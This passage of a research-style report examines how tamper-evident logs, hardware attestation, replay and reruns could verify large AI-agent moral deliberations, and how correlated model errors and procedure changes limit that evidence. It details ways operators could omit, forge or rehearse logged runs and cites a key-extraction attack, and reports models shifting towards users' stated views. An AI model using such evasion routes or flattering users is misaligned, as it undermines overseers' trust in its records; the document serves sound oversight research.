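The format by Birkholz and colleagues suits a deliberation best because it can hold the full text. However, message content is optional in that format, and some AI companies supply reasoning only in encrypted form, so auditors would need those companies' help to read it. Under Emirdag's rules, 10,000 agents that only argued with one another might produce almost no entries before their verdict. To protect privacy, Sharif forbids operators to store raw inputs and outputs in the log. A reviewer could use the hashes to confirm a passage the operator had kept elsewhere, but couldn't read one the operator had deleted.

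Emirdag also gives each agent a separate hash chain, and Sharif gives each session one. The chains prove the order of one agent's entries but not the order of different agents' entries. If agent 7 replied to an objection by agent 12, readers would have to rely on time stamps to tell whether the reply came before or after the other agents voted. An operator could also withhold an agent's entire chain without breaking any of the others. Sharif partly addresses this by requiring that an agent name each new session in its own chain when it splits its work into parallel sessions. A single tree for all the agents' passages would fix the order in which the log received them.

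The IETF has made more progress on the underlying methods than on formats for agents. According to slides from a July meeting (IETF, 2026), a standard for inclusion and consistency proofs took effect on 30 June. But Mirja Kühlewind's request for a session on auditing AI agents, made in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), was declined by the IETF on 6 July. At another meeting that month, Birkholz and a colleague presented their format as a possible extension to a standard for recorded conversations. The IETF minutes record support for the work but no decision to adopt it. The latest version of the proposal for a broader system, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), is also still a draft.

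### What the EU AI Act requires

All three drafts relate their formats to the logging rules in the European Union's AI Act, but those rules require much less than a full deliberation record. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the systems after release and oversee their operation. Providers, which develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, which use it professionally, must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

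A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is used for a listed purpose in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and the courts. A deliberation about population ethics would probably fall outside these categories. Even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't require operators to save every word an agent writes or to use hashes. Birkholz and colleagues quote several frameworks on protecting logs from tampering, but the AI Act isn't among them. Six months is also a short time to keep evidence for a decision that people might want to re-examine decades later.

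### What people can and cannot prove with a log

With a well-kept log and an outside copy of the root, people can prove that nobody has changed a passage since the log-keeper signed the root. They can also prove the order of the entries and which key signed them. This would expose the 200 rewritten passages, because a computer could recalculate all 10 million hashes within minutes and the new root would not match the outside copy.

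None of this proves that the entries were true when written. Birkholz and colleagues explain in their draft that a valid signature identifies the signer but "does not guarantee the truthfulness of its contents", and that nobody can detect changes made before signing. They were less careful in a slide for an IETF meeting, where they promised cryptographic proof that "recorded = actual behavior". An agent that controls its own log can omit entries or invent them, and anyone who steals a signing key can produce forgeries that look genuine.

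Emirdag gives every entry a number, so a missing number reveals a deleted entry. But in one version of the design, the operator's own software assigns the numbers. If that software never records a message, the message gets no number and leaves no gap.

Time stamps have a similar weakness because they prove that a text existed by a certain time, not that the agents wrote it then. Emirdag's custodian rejects entries that reach it more than 300 seconds after capture, but the operator reports the time of capture. An operator could let the agents deliberate in private, edit the result and feed it into the log at a natural pace. The operator could also make ten private runs and log only the one whose verdict it prefers.

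Deletions that the rules allow can also hide things reviewers would want to see. Under Sharif's rules, an operator who has to delete personal data replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash. Readers can see that an entry was deleted, but not whether it contained someone's address or an embarrassing instruction. Reviewers should ask an outsider to inspect an entry before the operator deletes it.

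### Independent log-keepers and secure hardware

An independent custodian makes it much harder to change the log later. In Emirdag's design, the custodian has no financial or operational interest in the agents' behaviour and gives the operator a signed receipt for every entry. If the operator and the custodian collude, they can still invent, suppress or alter evidence, which Emirdag calls the fundamental limitation of any two-party system. Sending every entry to three custodians with conflicting interests would make collusion harder. But if all three receive their entries from the operator's software, none of them will see what that software leaves out.

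Sharif proposes moving the recorder to a gateway between the agents and the outside world, which would copy each message before forwarding it and sign the copy with its own key. This captures messages that the operator would prefer to leave out, but it misses any that bypass the gateway, so the operator must have no other way to reach the agents.

Hardware attestation can help people check what ran on a particular machine. Some processors contain a secret key that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to extract. A reviewer sends the processor a fresh random number, and the processor signs that number along with a hash of the software it has loaded. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old signature. If the hash matches approved software, and that software logs every input and output, the reviewer has some assurance that the machine logged everything.

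The evidence from the log and the evidence from the hardware both have to be valid. Another presentation in the IETF slides describes an authentic entry in the log for which the hardware's answer to the random number is out of date. A reviewer can still accept that the entry is in the log, but shouldn't accept that an approved machine produced it.

Unlike ordinary hackers, operators can also open their own machines. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from some Intel processors by physically tapping the memory, with equipment costing less than $1,000. An operator with such a key could forge the processor's attestations. For an important deliberation, an outside group should probably guard the building where the machines are kept.

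### Accounting for computing

Attestation covers only the machines that reviewers know about. To look for others, reviewers could estimate how much computing the logged work should have needed and compare it with the operator's chip usage, electricity bills and payments for rented machines. A large surplus would suggest that the agents did work that is missing from the log.

The estimate would have to be very precise to catch a small deception. If it were accurate to within 5%, an operator could hide 500 million words, the output of 500 agents. The operator could also hide a private rehearsal with 100 agents, which would use only about 1% as much computing as the real deliberation, or a secret instruction to favour the critical-level view, which might take 20 words. This method is best at detecting large operations, such as nine discarded runs of the same size as the published one.

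### Replaying a run

Reviewers could also rerun the model on the logged input and check whether it produces the same text. A match would be strong evidence that the model wrote the passage and that the log contains everything the model was given. The test would probably expose a message that a person wrote and passed off as agent 412's. It might also expose a hidden instruction from an operator, because the instruction would have changed some of the agent's words.

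One presentation in the IETF slides argues that agents can't be replayed, so an exact copy of the data should be saved at the time of each action. The claim about replay is largely right for a whole run, because web pages and other outside sources change. A single step is easier to replay if the log includes what the model received from those sources.

Even then, the same model can give different answers to the same input. Reviewers can repeat the model's random choices if the operator logs the seed, but rounding is harder to control. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Servers process many requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a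 tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a model the same request 1,000 times, with settings that always select the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

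Reviewers can also check one token at a time, so they don't need a perfect match. They give the model the logged text up to a given token, see which token it would choose next, and then continue from the logged token whether or not it matches. A rounding difference then affects one token instead of the whole passage. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) introduced a test of this kind. With a shared random seed, the test could distinguish a model from a heavily compressed version of itself almost perfectly after 300 tokens.

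Reviewers need the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to run this test, but most leading AI companies keep them secret. The company could run the test itself, but then people would have to trust the company again. An outside auditor could instead run it on secure machines that the weights never leave.

Replay could also prevent operators from choosing among many runs if reviewers controlled the seed. The operator would first publish the hash of the model and the prompt, and reviewers would then roll dice to set the seed. The operator couldn't know what the agents would write, and could try again only by publicly asking for another seed. But the operator could still have tested prompts on other seeds beforehand and picked one that nearly always leads to the critical-level view.

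### How much people guided a discovery

A complete log could help answer questions like those raised in a dispute in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. According to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic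 said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them.

A complete log of human input would contain the prompts, the choice of databases, every message people sent during the 21 hours, and their decisions to stop or restart agents. Outsiders could then see whether people had asked for anything unusual or had told the agents which kind of enzyme to look for and where. The log would also need to include earlier trial runs, because people might have learned from one run what to ask for in the next.

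Standing instructions, which developers give a model before a conversation begins, would be especially important to record, because a log without them could miss much of the guidance people gave. According to the IETF minutes, one participant at the July meeting on recorded conversations asked whether logs should include these instructions and a list of the agents' tools.

Even a complete log of the search wouldn't resolve the whole dispute. It wouldn't show what was in Claude's training data, which would require a separate record of training, or whether the person who wrote a prompt had heard about the Copenhagen work from a colleague. Researchers could learn more by repeating the search with a prompt written by someone who knew nothing about either project.

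The same questions would arise if the 10,000 agents endorsed the critical-level view and their operator was known to favour it. Reviewers would want to read everything people wrote to the agents. This might be only a few thousand words, and it could be the most important part of the record to read in full.

### Testing whether a log is complete

Reviewers could start by checking that everything an agent read in the log matches either an earlier entry by another agent or an entry for outside material, and that everything an agent wrote passes the token-by-token replay. They could also compare the number of tokens in the log with separate counts from the gateway and the hardware. This comparison could reveal that something was missing, but it couldn't rule out a rehearsal on other machines.

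An independent team could test how much evidence a match provides by running several hundred small deliberations and secretly interfering with half of them. In some, a person would write messages in an agent's name. In others, the team would give the agents a hidden instruction, remove one agent's entire chain, or rehearse the deliberation elsewhere to choose a better prompt. Auditors would use the logs, replay tools and computing records to identify which deliberations had hidden activity. The untouched half would show how often they raised false alarms.

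The team should report results separately for each kind of interference. If auditors caught all 300 removed chains, people could be 95% confident that the auditors would miss no more than about 1% of similar cases. That estimate wouldn't apply to rehearsals, which may leave no trace in the log.

 Reaching the same confidence for all four kinds of interference would take a larger test, with about 2,400 deliberations.

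If auditors couldn't detect rehearsals, people would have to take the operator's word that none took place. Instead of letting the operator choose the prompt, they could have several outside groups each write one and commit to it by publishing its hash. A dice roll could then determine which prompt the agents receive, so an operator who had rehearsed might have prepared for a different one.

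## Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

Agreement between authentic records of five separate deliberations would show little if the agents all made the same mistakes. Rerunning a deliberation, or having several AI systems review one record, relies on the systems making largely independent mistakes. Critics say that leading AI systems are trained on much of the same text with similar methods, so they probably share many blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI to do safety research, warns that methods such as debate may fail on questions people find hard to judge, because nobody has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

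Engineers had a similar argument about software in the 1980s, and tested it with an experiment.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Estimates of its reliability often assumed that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the results against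 a program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times. Independent failures would have coincided about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these cases. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so one university's teaching could not explain it.

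Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had worked too casually, on too small a problem and with too little testing. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had never tested whether their programs failed independently. Two programs can contain different faults and still fail on the same input, so counting identical faults was not enough. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that they did not fail independently.

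Voting helped a great deal in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but much less than theory predicted. A single program failed on about 700 of the million tests on average, and a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about one.

### Why hard inputs are enough

Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their authors have nothing in common. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Two programs both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 2,500 inputs in a million. If their failures were independent, they would both fail on only 25 in a million. The correlation between their failures is about 0.5, because if one program fails, the input must be hard, and the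 other has a 50% chance of failing too.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee proved in 1985 that two programs written in the same way fail independently only if every input is equally hard. If p is the average chance that a program fails, the chance that both fail is p² plus the variance in the chance of failure across inputs.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended this to programs written using different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another, programs written using the two methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is a theoretical reason to hope that people could build AI systems with different weaknesses, but using different tools may not be enough.

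*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 AI models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle containing three points but computed the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger.

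Using different tools made identical failures only modestly less common. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs from different tools and 65% of pairs from the same tool.

### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

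This baseline is low because multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong answer. Some of the extra agreement could therefore occur between any two test-takers, including people. The 60% is also not a correlation, so it can't be used in the formula for the effective number of runs.

After Kim and colleagues adjusted for other factors, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Using models from different companies would therefore remove only a small part of the overlap in errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and designs were different.

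Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. It is calculated as:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. They would both be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is about 0.42. If each model is right on only 50% of questions, chance agreement is about 33%, and the same 80% agreement gives a CAPA of 0.70. The full measure also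 uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models whose top answers differ by a narrow margin still count as similar.

The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* reports that, across more than 130 models, errors became more similar as the models became more capable. Part of this trend may come from the test questions, because a very accurate model misses only the questions that are hardest, most misleading or marked with the wrong answer.

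### AI judges prefer models like themselves

Similar errors are a particular problem when one AI system checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

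A judge can produce this bias without any preference for its own family. If it makes the same mistake as the model it is marking, it will accept the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer that it judges to be wrong.

In the example, AI challengers that resembled the agents would tend to accept the arguments that people most need them to attack. Reviewers should therefore measure how similar each candidate's errors are to the agents' before choosing challengers, rather than assume that systems from different companies make different errors.

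### When every model is wrong

A vote can't produce the right answer if nobody voted for it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies this to language models. If all the models in a group get the same 5% of questions wrong, a vote among their answers can be right on at most 95%. The same limit applies to a router, software that chooses which model answers each question.

Chen measured this joint failure rate with up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

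| Task | Questions that every model got wrong | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, free answers, 67 models | 17 of 330 | 5.2% |
| Hard programming problems, 18 models | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice, 52 models | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| Graduate-level science, free answers | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |

These rates are rough because the counts are small, and the 95% interval for mathematics runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best single model got 83.6% of the mathematics questions right. Picking a correct answer whenever any of the 67 models gave one would have raised that to 94.8%, but people would need to know which model to believe on each question. Four routers that Chen tested on 15 models and an easier mix of questions captured almost none of the possible gain.

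Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all of them fail. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. In one case, four outcomes are equally likely: all three are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. In another case, the four equally likely outcomes are that none is wrong or that one of the three possible pairs is. In both cases, any two models are wrong together a quarter of the time, just as if they were independent. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time in the first case and never in the second. In Chen's mathematics test, an estimate based on pairs predicted a joint failure rate of 2.1%, less than half the actual rate.

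The limit applies only to methods that choose among answers the models have already given. Agents that discuss a question might reach an answer that none of them started with.

### When one model keeps agreeing with itself

Repeated runs of one model can agree strongly on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate course, who asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each science or competition mathematics question 50 times. On the graduate-level science questions, which had four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

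Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model than GPT-4.1. Ding ran the model ten times on each of 48 science questions. On 88% of the questions, it gave the same answer in at least eight of the ten runs, and that answer was wrong for 36% of those questions. These percentages apply only to these models and questions, and some questions may have ambiguous or incorrect answer keys.

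Models from different companies also made some of the same errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 science questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those 15. Ding expected them to match on only about 31%, or between four and five, based on how often each model chose each option when it was wrong.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same data to study what produces a wrong consensus. They simulated runs that were independent except that the model had a stable preference among the answers to each question. This preference alone reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on the science questions, and 59% to 78% on the mathematics problems. More runs would mostly measure that preference more precisely, whether or not it favored the right answer.

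### What a hundred runs add

Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between errors in repeated answers from one model, and 0.42 between errors from different models of similar accuracy. The effective number of independent runs is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of runs and r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.80, a hundred runs count as 100/(1 + 99 × 0.80), or about 1.25 independent runs.

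Studies of AI judges have measured lower correlations. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 judges and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors by judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, but stronger correlations among the most accurate ones, including those from different companies.

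| Errors compared | Correlation | Effective number for 10 runs | Effective number for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's repeated answers (Chen) | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Different models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Judges from different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Ten judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The effective number can't exceed 1/r, however many runs people add, and 1/r is below five even in the last row. Adding judges also helps little in practice. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges were equivalent to about two independent ones when deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

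These figures describe performance over many questions, but the example has only one. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) explains that separate runs of one model on one question can be independent of each other. A hundred runs may therefore show very precisely which answer the model gives most often, but not how it performs on other questions. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on competition mathematics, a statistical test found a clear majority answer on 24% of the questions, although on average the model's most common answer appeared in less than half of the runs.

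Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe calculate that the best way to measure a model's average behaviour, if every run takes the same resources, is to run it once on each of many questions. Reviewers with enough resources for 100 runs would therefore learn more about the agents' reliability by giving them 100 different problems with known answers than by asking about happy people 100 times.

### Building systems that fail differently

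Defenders of reruns can accept these measurements and argue that people can deliberately design systems to be diverse. Even the unplanned diversity in the software experiments reduced failures. In Ron and colleagues' study, single programs failed on an average of 387 tests in a million, while majority votes among three programs failed on an average of 131. The worst single program failed on more than 10,000, but no group of three failed on more than 419.

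Diversity can help language models too. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among different models to choose from candidate answers. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates, this method scored 20 percentage points higher on a mathematics competition and 6.6 points higher on graduate-level science than choosing DeepSeek's most common answer. It made no difference on mathematics tests that the models had nearly mastered.

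But mixing models can also make results worse. Chen tested every possible group of three from 15 models. On hard multiple-choice questions, a majority vote scored an average of 10 percentage points below the group's best member, since two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Chen also compared three answers from a mix of similarly accurate models with three answers from the best model alone. The mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average. On competition mathematics the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

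People should therefore look for systems that are about equally good but fail on different questions. *SynthAVE* found that adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. For a moral deliberation, developers might also need to train systems on different philosophical traditions or, as in Shulman's plan, with different approaches to reasoning. They would then have to measure whether the systems made different mistakes. Knight and Leveson recommended a similar approach for software, because hardware engineers study how components fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the designs different.

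### From exam questions to long arguments

Another reply is that errors on exam questions may be weak evidence about long deliberations. Agents with several days can check sources, test objections and correct one another, while a model answering an exam question may have only one attempt. Wrong answers to open questions are also less likely to match. Ding found that wrong answers to the mathematics problems were often scattered.

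In Chen's results, by contrast, at least one model got each of 79 science questions right in multiple-choice form, but every model got the same ten wrong when the models had to write their own answers. With four options, at least one model in a large group will often guess correctly. Multiple-choice tests may therefore overstate how often models agree on the same wrong answer but understate how often they all miss the right one.

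The example has some features of both formats. A choice between the total view and the critical-level view is like a test question with two options, so two runs that are both wrong must have chosen the same option. Finding an objection that nobody has suggested is much more like writing a free answer, and every run could miss the objection.

### What disagreement can still show

Disagreement between systems can expose an error even when their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right. If two systems give incompatible answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, however similar their training was. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave different answers about 40% of the time. Comparing their answers would have revealed a problem in those cases, and in every case where only one model was wrong.

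Engineers have long compared the outputs of two programs to catch errors. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system near Gothenburg in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control parts of its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Both designs needed a safe response to disagreement, and neither could detect an error if both programs made the same one.

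People could treat reruns in the same way. If the runs disagreed, people would delay creating the 10 billion people and investigate. If the runs agreed, they would continue with the other checks instead of treating the matter as settled. A delay is not always safe, because some decisions become harder or impossible later, but it is usually easier to reverse than creating a new population.

### A test with open-ended arguments

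To find out whether shared errors matter as much in long arguments, researchers could collect 400 arguments of 5,000 words each in ethics, law and history. Each would contain one serious flaw that a panel of experts agreed on. Half would be real arguments whose flaws were discovered only after the models' training ended. Experts would insert the flaws in the other half. Comparing the two halves would show whether planted flaws are easier to find. The researchers would also include sound arguments to measure false alarms.

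Ten systems from different developers, ten runs of one system, and ten philosophers from different traditions would separately write an assessment of every argument. Each philosopher would need about 133 hours just to read the flawed arguments. Graders who didn't know where each assessment came from would decide whether it identified the flaw.

The most important result would be the share of flaws that all ten systems in a group missed. If each system found 70% of the flaws and their misses were independent, all ten would miss a given flaw only about six times in a million. If all ten missed the same 40 of the 400 flaws, the share missed by all ten in similar arguments would probably be between 7% and 13%, and an eleventh system of the same sort would be unlikely to help much.

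The philosophers' results would help to explain the overlap. If the philosophers missed the same 40 flaws, those flaws would probably be hard for anyone to find. If they found most of them, the AI systems would share a blind spot that people could help to correct. The test would not cover conflicts between moral intuitions, because experts don't agree on the answers.

Researchers could then repeat the test in two other forms. In one, the systems would choose which of four passages contained the flaw, to show how well multiple-choice results predict performance on open arguments. In the other, teams of agents from each developer would discuss every argument for several days before writing their assessments. If fewer flaws were missed by all the teams, people would have reason to trust agreement between long deliberations more than the exam results suggest. If the teams still missed nearly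 all the same flaws, it would make more sense to develop different kinds of systems before paying for more reruns.

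## Do AI moral conclusions change when only the procedure changes?

Even if the agents in the example shared no blind spots, their verdict might have depended on the order in which they read the arguments, how long they deliberated, or whether they worked alone or in groups. If so, the record shows only one of several possible outcomes, even if its passages contain no errors. Random sampling, adversarial review and traced summaries can't reveal the other outcomes because they all examine that one record. A rerun can, but only if people change the procedure. People can rely more on a single well-checked record if AI moral verdicts vary little when the procedure changes.

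### The same reasons in a different order

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind) tested four leading models on 200 dilemmas. Half were about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. Each dilemma had one reason for an action and one against it. A scripted user described the dilemma, raised both reasons and asked the model what to do.

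The researchers wrote 60 versions of each conversation. The two reasons came in either order, in the same message or separate ones. The user favoured the action, opposed it or stated no view. The user also added a relevant new fact, small talk or nothing, and the additions were sometimes in capital letters. Across four models, this made 48,000 conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models tested, rated each reply from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). In a sample, its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time.

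Reversing the order of the reasons changed whether a model recommended or opposed the action in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons across two messages instead of one did so in 10% to 24%. Models' recommendations tended to follow whichever reason came last, but on average this effect was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages. Separate messages are more relevant to a long deliberation, where agents receive arguments one after another.

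When the user stated a view, Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift significantly towards it. The other three models did, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points (2% to 6.5% of the scale) and by as much as 1.5 points in individual cases. Models were also more likely to defend the user's preferred choice after hearing it, sometimes in language meant to let the user go ahead with a clear conscience. Someone who read only one of these conversations would see a verdict and the reasons for it, but no sign that the model might have defended the opposite verdict for a different user.

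### Testing reasoning without an answer key

Tennant and colleagues didn't have to decide which recommendations were right, because they compared each model only with itself. Their analogy is a model that outputs 4 for 3 + 1 but 5 for 1 + 3. A reader can tell that it has made a mistake without reading its working.

The comparison assumes that the order of the reasons is morally irrelevant. That is safe when researchers set the order, but in an ordinary conversation a person might save the most important reason for last. The comparison also can't show that a consistent model reasons well, since a model that always said "yes" would be consistent too. Adding relevant new facts helped test whether the models' answers changed when they should. In everyday dilemmas, these facts shifted all four models' answers, by up to 0.66 points. But in the dilemmas about AI agents, Claude's answers shifted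 by only about 0.15 points when the new fact favoured the action, so some of its resistance to users' views may come from a general tendency to stick to its advice.

Developers can also train a model to be consistent without improving its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model in moral argument using rewards it gave itself. When the options came in reverse order, the model changed its verdict on 14.3% of highly ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. But when it was given each side's account of the same dispute, it sided with the speaker about as often as before training (44.0%, compared with 45.3%).

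### How often verdicts change by chance

Tennant and colleagues ran each version only once, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt. So chance may explain some of the switches, though not the tendency to favour the last reason.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this background variation in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned blame to the writer, the other party, both or neither. The researchers then changed trivial details, retold the story from another point of view, asked for an explanation before the verdict, or moved the same instructions to a system message, which a model receives before the user's message.

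| Model | No change | Trivial edits | New point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

The "no change" column gives the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree. The other columns show how often a single verdict differed from the model's usual one, so trivial edits can appear to have less effect than no change.

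GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model across identical reruns, but by far the most sensitive to where the instructions appeared. People who relied on a hundred identical reruns would therefore have been far too confident in its verdicts.

Verdicts were also much less stable when blame was hard to assign. Across all the changes to the stories, the models changed 54% of their "no one at fault" verdicts but only 9% of their verdicts that the other party was at fault. A question that has divided philosophers for decades is probably more like the cases where blame was hard to assign. Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when only the instructions or their order changed.

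Telling a model which moral theory to use may not make it consistent either. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, had models answer within one school of thought at a time, such as utilitarianism. They then turned the answers into logical statements and looked for contradictions. The highest contradiction rate was 78%.

### How discussion moves a group

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared single models with groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed classic dilemmas for six rounds, and then each copy privately rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to harm one person to benefit many.

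In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion. On average, discussion raised the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 80%. The effect was strongest for Gemma 3, and GPT-4.1 showed it only in groups of three. When the harm was caused indirectly, such as by flipping a switch, discussion made no significant difference.

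Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes people more sensitive to outcomes. Keshmirian and colleagues found different patterns in the models. Some became less sensitive to moral rules, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them.

This experiment shows why reruns need a comparison with agents who work alone. If discussion pushes every group the same way, five reruns with groups of 10,000 agents will agree, and comparing them only with each other won't reveal the effect. The experiment doesn't show whether discussion would favour the total view or the critical-level view, because both judge populations by adding up welfare.

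The format of the discussion matters too. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss 1,000 of the forum's most contested posts. When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's answers, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of discussions with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%.

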